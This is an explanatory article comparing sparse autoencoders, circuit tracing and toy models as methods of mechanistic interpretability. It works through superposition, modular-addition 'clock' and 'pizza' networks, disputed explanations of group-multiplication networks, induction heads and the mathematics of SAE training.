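# Feature dictionaries, circuit tracing and toy models: three ways of interpreting neural networks compared

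## What are these methods looking for inside a network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output, and mostly they do not know what those steps are. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work them out. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that people understand a network's decision-making when knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. They divide the work into taking the network apart, forming a hypothesis about each part, and testing those hypotheses.

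Sparse autoencoders produce a list, or dictionary, of the things a network represents. Circuit tracing follows how the network's internal parts affect one another as it produces an output. Toy models are networks small enough for a researcher to work out everything they do.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. Its first step is to look up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each token. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and a stack of layers modifies it. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). Both read the current vector, compute something from it, and add the result back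 in. If *h* is the stream, then layer *n* does this:

*h′* = *h*ₙ₋₁ + Attention(*h*ₙ₋₁), and then *h*ₙ = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

So the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. (The formula omits a rescaling step that slightly complicates the sums.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, the layers affect one another only through it, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This is a large part of why transformers can be analyzed at all, since a sum can be split into its terms and each term comes from a known part of the network.

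The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information from the stream at one position to the stream at another. It separately calculates how much weight to give each position and what information to copy from it. In "Mary lost her keys, so she", a head at "she" might copy information from "Mary". Without heads, the prediction at each position could draw only on the token there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can learn only which tokens tend to follow a given token, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

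The MLP works on each position separately, and its units are called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero, to get its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

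The residual stream, which carries the neurons' results between layers, has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues expected a bottleneck like this to be unusually hard to interpret.

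### Activations and directions

Activation also refers to the whole list of numbers that a network computes at one stage of processing an input. A list of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and much of the field rests on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space.

Suppose a network's activations have two dimensions and the direction for "this text is French" is (0.6, 0.8). To measure how French an activation is, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and add the results. The activation (3, 4) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, which is strongly French, while (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, which is not French at all. Ranking the two activations by their first number alone would put them in the wrong order, because 4 is greater than 3.

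Single coordinates in the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a network that behaves identically. But the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gave researchers a reason to hope that single neurons would mean something.

The claim that concepts are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), separates a weak version, that some concepts are directions, from a strong version, that all are. The weak version has good support. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of activations, can detect many concepts, and adding a direction to a model's activations often changes its behaviour in the expected way. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that the strong version is false for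 some models.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treated features as directions. Barez and colleagues allow any geometric structure in activation space, provided that it predicts a concept and causally affects it. A feature, then, is a property of the input or of the computation that the network itself represents, in whatever shape. A latent is one unit in a dictionary that researchers have trained. Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that they match what the network represents, though this needs to be tested.

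### Why single neurons looked hopeless

The obvious first approach is to interpret neurons one at a time, and this sometimes worked in image models. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found neurons that fire for curves at a particular angle and others that fire for dog heads in any pose. But another neuron in the same network fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The researchers looked for a subtle property that these had in common and found none. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. Connections between them are even harder to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

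Neurons looked harder to interpret in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and found a neuron that fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater then scored neurons and dictionary latents for interpretability without knowing which were which. The examples covered the full range of activation strengths, because many neurons look interpretable if one inspects only the inputs that activate them most. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12. The sample was small (162 neurons and latents) and the rater was a co-author of the paper, but these limitations can't easily explain the gap.

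The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Bricken and colleagues also showed that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. For example, a network might have a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can always predict the token after A but has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two inputs.

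All this is now disputed, though for some years the field took it as settled and moved on to learned dictionaries. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the classic evidence, including the car example he had helped publish in *Zoom In*. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggest that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work at the same company, Goodfire, likewise report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons can be described concisely.

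Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with a neuron firing for unrelated reasons on different occasions. For example, one neuron promotes the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

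Even a network of readable neurons, however, might need a very long explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly intact. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

### Circuits

To explain how a network's parts produce an output, and not only what each part represents, researchers look for a circuit, a small subgraph of the network that is said to produce one behaviour. Olah and colleagues originally defined a circuit's nodes as features and its edges as the weights between them. One of their examples is a car detector in InceptionV1, whose incoming weights make it fire when there are windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. A claim like this is falsifiable because anyone who understands the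 circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

In a transformer, the nodes may be attention heads, whole MLP layers, or latents. Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of search. One starts from a dataset that requires some ability, such as comparing two numbers, and looks for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's performance on it. The other starts from a single prompt and follows the interactions among latents that led to the model's answer. Circuit tracing is the second kind and produces an attribution graph, which shows how much each active latent contributed to later latents and to the output.

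### Ablation, patching and steering

Whether someone proposes a latent or a circuit, the main way to test it is to interfere with the network and see what changes.

*Ablation* removes an activation, often by setting it to zero. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that was active on Arabic script. When they ablated it, the model became worse at predicting the Arabic-script tokens in a passage and somewhat better at predicting a full stop.

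*Patching* replaces an activation with one from another input. For example, a researcher might ask a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which is Austin, and suspect that a certain activation carries "Texas". To test this, the researcher can run the model on the same question about Oakland, copy the corresponding activation, and paste it into the Dallas run. If the answer becomes Sacramento, the activation carried the state. If it stays Austin, either the suspicion was wrong or another part of the network carries the same information.

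*Steering* adds to an activation. Bricken and colleagues prompted their model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the Arabic latent at the highest value they had observed for it. The model then generated text that fitted their interpretation of the latent.

Results like these are stronger evidence than a correlation, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses. Features that differ in important ways can also be correlated, which makes them easy to confuse. Olah and colleagues give the example of detectors for fur texture and dog bodies, which would fire on many of the same photographs. An intervention changes one thing and holds the rest of the input and the network fixed, so any difference in the output must come from that change. Ablation also tests a dictionary on something it wasn't trained for, because a sparse autoencoder learns only from activations and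 has no access to what later layers do with them.

Still, people sometimes infer too much from interventions. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse requests. As Barez and colleagues point out, this does not show that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

### What each method takes in, returns and leaves out

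| Method | Question | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | What does the network represent? | Activations from one place in the network, collected over a large body of text | A dictionary of latents, each with a direction and a set of inputs that make it fire |
| Circuit tracing | What causes what? | One prompt, the model, and trained substitutes for its MLP layers | A graph of contributions running from the prompt through latents to the output |
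| Toy model | What does a complete explanation look like? | A small network or synthetic dataset, built for the purpose | A full account of the computation, with known right answers to check against |

A feature dictionary does not describe the network's mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues consider this a limitation in principle, because latents describe the inputs and outputs of those mechanisms, which lie in the weights and nonlinear functions. A dictionary is also an unordered list, so it does not explain how the directions for, say, the months of the year are arranged relative to one another, and that arrangement may matter to how the network uses them.

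Circuit tracing looks for the causes of a model's output on one prompt at a time. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe attribution graphs as sources of hypotheses that interventions have to confirm. They also compare a graph to the execution trace of a program. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general. Graphs also contain error nodes, which represent the parts of the model's activity that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Often there are so many error nodes that researchers cannot follow the path they want to trace.

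With toy models, the gap is between the small network and the large one. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, while GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96 layers with MLPs throughout. They left out the MLPs partly because they had had much less success in understanding them. Toy models do show how strange a correct explanation can be. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock, by using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. Labelling latents and reading graphs both depend on a person or another model identifying what a part is for, so these methods could miss a mechanism that nobody would have guessed.

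The methods also have a shared history. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces the sparse autoencoder back to a toy model of superposition, and circuit tracing defines its nodes using models closely related to the sparse autoencoder. If their shared assumption that features are sparse directions is wrong somewhere, all three could go wrong together, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

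*How To Open the Black Box*, an abstract from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, presents dictionaries and circuit-tracing models as complementary. They may well be, but complementary methods can still give conflicting accounts. So the first question is whether the findings agree when different methods examine the same computation. The second is whether the findings can explain the decisions of large models. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit methods explain why a model produced one particular token, whereas a decision such as whether to help with a request can span hundreds of tokens.

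## What does a fully understood toy model show?

Researchers use the term "toy model" for two different things. Some toy models illustrate a hypothesis. The researcher decides what the features are, generates data from them, and checks whether a small network behaves as the hypothesis predicts. Others are small networks trained on a simple task, such as arithmetic. The researcher does not know in advance what method the network will learn, and tries to work it out from the weights.

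### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to illustrate the superposition hypothesis. They wanted to know whether superposition really would arise if the features were sparse, meaning rarely active. They generated lists of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number was zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list, *x*, into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and then reconstruct it:

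*h* = *Wx*, and then *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each feature has its own column in the weight matrix *W*. That column, *W*ᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores the feature, and the transposed matrix *W*ᵀ reads the features back along the same directions. The list *b* contains adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimizes the average of this loss:

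*L* = Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²

Here *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The weighting reflects that some features help a real model make predictions far more than others.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden dimension, and we can work it out by hand with a few simplifying assumptions. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, the two are independent and equally important, and there is no bias. The network could store the first feature and ignore the second, with *W* = (1, 0). It then always outputs 0 for the second feature, which is wrong by 1 whenever that feature is active, so the average error is *p*.

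Alternatively, the network could store the features as opposites, with *W* = (1, −1). Now *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. If only the first feature is active, *h* is 1 and the outputs are ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0, both correct. The outputs are also correct if only the second feature is active. The scheme fails only when both are active, because they cancel out and both outputs are 0. The loss is then 2, and this happens with probability *p*², so the average loss is 2*p*².

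At *p* = 0.05, storing one feature gives an average loss of 0.05, and storing both as opposites gives 0.005, a tenth as much. The two losses are equal at *p* = 0.5. The advantage of storing opposites requires the ReLU. Without it, the outputs would be 1 and −1 when only the first feature is active, and the average loss from storing opposites would be 2*p*, which is worse than ignoring one feature.

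Whether storing both features is better also depends on their importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance *I*, ignoring the second gives a loss of *Ip*, while storing both gives a loss of (1 + *I*)*p*². If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, storing both is better only when *p* is below 1/11.

To map these trade-offs by experiment, Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10, varied the sparsity of both features, and trained ten networks for each combination. The networks either left out the second feature, stored it in superposition, or gave it a dimension of its own, and the borders between these outcomes on the map were mostly sharp. The researchers called the map a phase diagram, by analogy with the diagrams that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Sharp borders are expected, because the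 arrangement with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two loss curves cross.

In a comment published alongside the paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly (again without biases). He found an arrangement that the original team had not considered, in which both features point the same way and the network cannot distinguish them. In the simplified version above, each output is then (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, which is correct when both features are active or neither is, and off by a half when only one is. The average loss is *p*(1 − *p*), which is always lower than *p*, and lower than 2*p*² once *p* is above 1/3. This third arrangement is therefore already better than the first two at *p* = 0.5, where their losses are equal.

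### Many features

With more features, the network has more ways to share. To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

*Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature *i*, and the denominator measures how much all the features, including *i* itself, lie along its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Two features pointing in opposite directions score 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each. Five features pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon score 2/5 each, because they share two dimensions equally.

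When the team trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions like these, including 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/3 for triangles. They thought this geometry looked "too elegant to be true" and suspected it was partly a quirk of the toy model. They were more confident that real networks would also have superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons that a variant of their model produced. Another variant computed the absolute values of up to 100 sparse features using 40 neurons, so networks can calculate with features in superposition as well as store them.

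When features tend to occur together, the network gives them perpendicular directions if there is room, and otherwise places them side by side. If there is even less room, it merges them into a single direction. This merging complicates the idea of a correct list of features, because the network represents two of the experimenter's features as one.

Superposition also creates connections that serve no purpose. If two features have overlapping directions, activating one slightly activates the other, and the weights that read one also pick up a little of the other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe these accidental connections as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than on one example. They say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid these connections.

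Several outside groups reproduced the basic results when the paper came out. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, also found that the phase diagram looks quite different with other activation functions. In a more recent reproduction, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found that too little training can make features appear to be in superposition. Bal trained networks with 20 dimensions and between 20 and 160 features. With 20 features, there is no reason for features to share dimensions, yet at a sparsity of 0.99 about 82% of them appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps. A very sparse feature appears in few training examples, so the network learns it slowly. When Bal increased the training to 8,000 steps, every feature got its own dimension.

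With more features than dimensions, Bal found the expected pattern, and no feature had its own dimension at a sparsity of 0.8 or above. Some of the other numbers are less reliable, because Bal's version of the dimensionality formula does not rescale *W*ᵢ to length 1. For example, at zero sparsity Bal's table gives all 160 features a dedicated dimension in a network that has only 20 dimensions. Bal also reports a new "diffuse sharing" regime, in which each of 160 features has a dimensionality of about 0.08 despite large weights. The original formula would give about 0.11, close to an equal share of the dimensions (20/160 = 0.125), so this may just be ordinary superposition among many features.

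### Adding numbers on a circle

The researchers knew the superposition model's features from the start, but Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had to discover the features of the networks they studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained small transformers to add modulo 113, where 112 + 1 is 0, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The networks soon got the training pairs right but failed on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, their accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

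The method that the networks learned treats addition as rotation. A network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. It stores the cosine and sine of the angle. To add two angles, the attention and MLP layers combine these values in the way that school trigonometry prescribes:

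cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The cosine is largest when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens exactly when *c* is the right answer.

For example, 3 + 4 modulo 5 is 2, because the ordinary sum is 7 and subtracting 5 leaves 2. With *k* = 1, each step round the circle is 72 degrees. The candidate 2 differs from 7 by five steps, a full turn, so its score is 1. The candidate 1 differs by six steps, a full turn plus 72 degrees, so its score is cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The table also includes a second circle on which each step is twice as long.

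| Candidate *c* | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

Using both circles makes the right answer stand out much more, because the wrong answers that score well on one circle score badly on the other. This matters more with a larger modulus. Modulo 113, the best wrong answer on a single circle scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

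They tested this explanation by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. In another test, they kept only the ten directions in the MLP activations (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) that the output should depend on if the explanation was correct, and the loss halved. When they removed only those ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing.

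The explanation also showed that grokking is less sudden than it looks. The researchers measured how well the network would do with only its five final frequencies, and found that the circular method had been developing for thousands of passes while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped later, as the network lost the weights it had used to memorize the training pairs, but the researchers could not predict when the jump would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes that training finds these frequencies because some get a head start from the random initial weights.

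### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues had strong evidence about their own networks, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that very similar networks can add by another method. They called the rotation method the clock. It requires the network to multiply values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*, which attention makes possible. They then trained a transformer with its attention fixed to weight all positions equally. This network also learned to add modulo 59 perfectly and to arrange the numbers in circles.

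What it did next was different. Instead of adding the angles, it averaged the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the average is on. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The score for candidate *c* is roughly

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

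The first factor is the distance of the average from the centre, and the second is the clock's formula. Because of the first factor, the two methods should score sums differently. Modulo 5, the pairs 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all make 2. A clock should give the right answer the same score for each pair. On a single circle with *k* = 1, a pizza should give it scores of 1, 0.81 and 0.31, because the average gets closer to the centre as the two numbers move apart. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle average to a point near the centre, where all the slices meet, so the network needs several circles to compensate for one another's weak scores. It got 33% of the sums right with only one circle left in place, and 91% with three.

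On each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. If nobody had thought of the pizza formula, 75% might have passed for a decent fit with some noise, so an explanation that accounts for most of a network's behaviour may still be wrong.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention at various settings between fixed and ordinary. As attention got stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching at stronger attention. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers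 left unexplained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that these varied networks all implement a single, more abstract algorithm.

### Two explanations of the same network

The clock and the pizza are different methods used by different networks. In a more awkward case, two teams studied the same task with the same network design and disagreed about which method the networks used.

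In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks trained to combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Such a system is called a group, and modular addition is a simpler example. They argued that networks solve all such tasks by a generalization of the clock. Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, provides ways to assign a matrix ρ(*a*) to each element *a* of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The network, they said, looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*. The trace is largest at the right answer. For rotations it equals 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), the same formula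 as the clock's.

They had a good deal of evidence. Two of this group's several matrix representations accounted for 85% of the variation in the network's scores, and the loss fell by 70% when they discarded the remaining 15%. They also found the matrices in the weights and activations. Ablating the parts they described as essential ruined performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from one trivial case in which the matrices are single numbers. In their account, each neuron checks a simple fact about the cards. Suppose we want to know whether two rearrangements together move card 1 to place 5. We only need to know where the first one puts card 1, and which place the second one empties into place 5. If these are the same place, the answer is yes. A neuron can do this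 by giving each of the five places a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and using the opposite numbers for the second rearrangement. The two numbers add up to zero if the places match, and otherwise they don't. Because ReLU removes negative values, it takes a pair of neurons with opposite signs to catch every mismatch. There are 25 combinations of card and place, and the answers for all of them identify the final arrangement. (The groupings of permutations that these neurons use are called cosets.)

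This account makes some odd predictions. If all that matters is whether the total is zero, flipping the sign of both numbers should not affect accuracy, but flipping only one should destroy it. Averaged over 128 networks, accuracy was 100% with both signs flipped and 0% with one flipped. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a single neuron could then detect every mismatch. The loss did fall, which Chughtai and colleagues' account does not predict.

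Stander and colleagues could also explain why most of the earlier evidence had looked convincing. The number of cosets that two permutations share is correlated with the traces, so a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that resemble traces. Ablations can show that a component matters without showing what it computes, and here they did not settle which account was right, because much the same weights are important under both.

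*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both teams had missed much of the networks' structure, and gives an explanation that combines theirs. To check it, the researchers tried to use it to prove a minimum level of performance for each network. This worked for a large fraction of the networks, but many of the others did not fit the explanation. A later theoretical paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), concerns the frequencies (in the general sense that includes the matrix representations) that two-layer networks learn on such tasks. Both teams had seen these frequencies in the weights but disagreed about what the network did with them.

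### From two layers to large models

Induction heads are probably the best example of a mechanism that researchers found in a toy model and then looked for in language models. Elhage and colleagues first identified them in 2021, in two-layer, attention-only transformers. An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. For example, if a story introduces a character called Orla Venn and later mentions "Orla" again, an induction head can predict that "Venn" comes next. The model cannot have learned this invented surname in training, so it has to get it from the text.

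Two heads do this together. In the first layer, one head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Venn" also records that "Orla" came just before. In the second layer, the induction head at the later "Orla" attends to the position that holds this information, which is "Venn", and raises the score of that token as the next word. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, calls these two operations prefix matching and copying. This version of the mechanism needs two layers because the second head depends on what the first has written into the residual stream.

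Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for much of what larger models learn from their context. They measured this learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads appear abruptly during training, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that they take longer to appear when the context is longer.

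Ablations in language models support part of this proposal. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test on artificial sequences that the models could predict only by learning from the context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance, so it may have had another way to do the task. These results show that induction heads matter for such sequences, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary text, which gives a model many more ways to use its context.

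### What toy models prove and what they assume

Researchers can be more certain about how a toy network works than about how a larger model does. Stander and colleagues could check their account against every possible input, because there are only 14,400 pairs of permutations of five cards. They also had a small network, a thoroughly studied task, and the right mathematics to describe it. The work was still hard, and Chughtai and colleagues, a capable team with the same advantages, had reached a different conclusion. Nobody can list every input to a language model, so an account of one of its circuits that rests on correlations and a few ablations has weaker support than Chughtai and colleagues' account had.

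The superposition model proves that ordinary training can pack more features into a network than the network has dimensions, but it does not prove that this happens in language models. The result depends on the features being distinct, rarely active, and more numerous than the dimensions, and the experimenters built all three properties into the data. They also trained the network to reconstruct every feature, whereas a language model only needs to keep what helps it predict text. Elhage and colleagues had no list of real features to compare with. Their main evidence that the model was realistic was that it reproduced known patterns, such as polysemantic neurons. Recent disputes about how polysemantic neurons really are have weakened that argument.

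If these assumptions hold, researchers can often recover sparse features from a compressed representation without knowing the features' directions beforehand. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is an established problem called sparse coding, or dictionary learning, and suggested applying its methods to the activations of trained networks. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge soon tried this with a sparse autoencoder, starting with toy data whose features they knew.

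## What does a sparse autoencoder find?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does roughly the reverse of the toy model of superposition, which compressed many sparse features into a few dimensions. An SAE converts an activation into a much longer list of latents, nearly all of them zero. Researchers don't specify which features it should find. They assume only that each activation is the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

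### From activations to latents

Researchers first choose one place in the network. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, chose the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They expected to find abstract concepts there, and the stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training an autoencoder on it takes less compute. They then ran the model on a large body of text and recorded the activations at that point.

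An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list *f* with one number for each latent:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

Each row of the matrix *E* belongs to one latent, and *b* contains an adjustable constant for each. Because of the ReLU, a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

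Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of latent *i*, and *c* is another list of constants. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimize the average of this loss:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the latent activations.

Without the sparsity penalty, an SAE could learn a useless dictionary. With twice as many latents as dimensions, it could use one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the activations. The penalty favours reconstructions that use few latents. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

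Training can also lower the penalty without making fewer latents active. Halving a latent's activity and doubling the length of its direction halves its penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. To prevent this, Templeton and colleagues multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its direction. Other teams keep every direction at length 1.

### Three directions in a plane

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the network stores three features in directions 120 degrees apart: *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE has found exactly these directions and uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, and that all the constants are zero.

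| Activation | Encoder values before ReLU | Latents | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*d*₁ = (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2*d*₁ |
| *d*₁ + *d*₂ = (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5*d*₁ + 0.5*d*₂ |

The SAE recovers the single feature exactly, because ReLU removes the two negative values. It identifies the right two latents for the sum, but at half strength. The two directions point partly against each other, so each feature lowers the other's reading by half, an effect called interference.

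Changing the encoder cannot fix this. Doubling its weights would correct the pair, but the single feature would then come out as 4. To read the first feature correctly both alone and in every pair, a row of the encoder would have to give 1 for *d*₁ and 0 for each of the other two directions. But the three directions add up to zero, so any row's outputs for them must also add up to zero, not 1.

A slower method could search for the smallest set of latents that adds up to the activation, and it would find *d*₁ + *d*₂ at full strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in general. For a single linear map to read back every combination of features, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of features, while roughly linear growth is enough for a sparse search.

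Bricken and colleagues tried several of the stronger methods but chose the SAE because it works better with billions of examples, and because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself could not extract. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, which would be subject to the same interference. In real models the errors should usually be smaller than in this example, since thousands of dimensions leave room for directions that overlap much less.

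### Shrinkage, dead latents and lost general concepts

The L1 penalty makes latents too weak even when there is no interference. If the activation is 2*d*₁ and only the first latent is active, the loss is (2 − *f*₁)² + λ*f*₁, which is lowest at *f*₁ = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the latent's strength is 1.8 instead of 2. To measure this shrinkage in SAEs trained on a toy model, Bal kept the same latents active and refitted their strengths to give the best reconstruction. In the SAE with an L1 penalty, the strengths rose by 22.5% on average.

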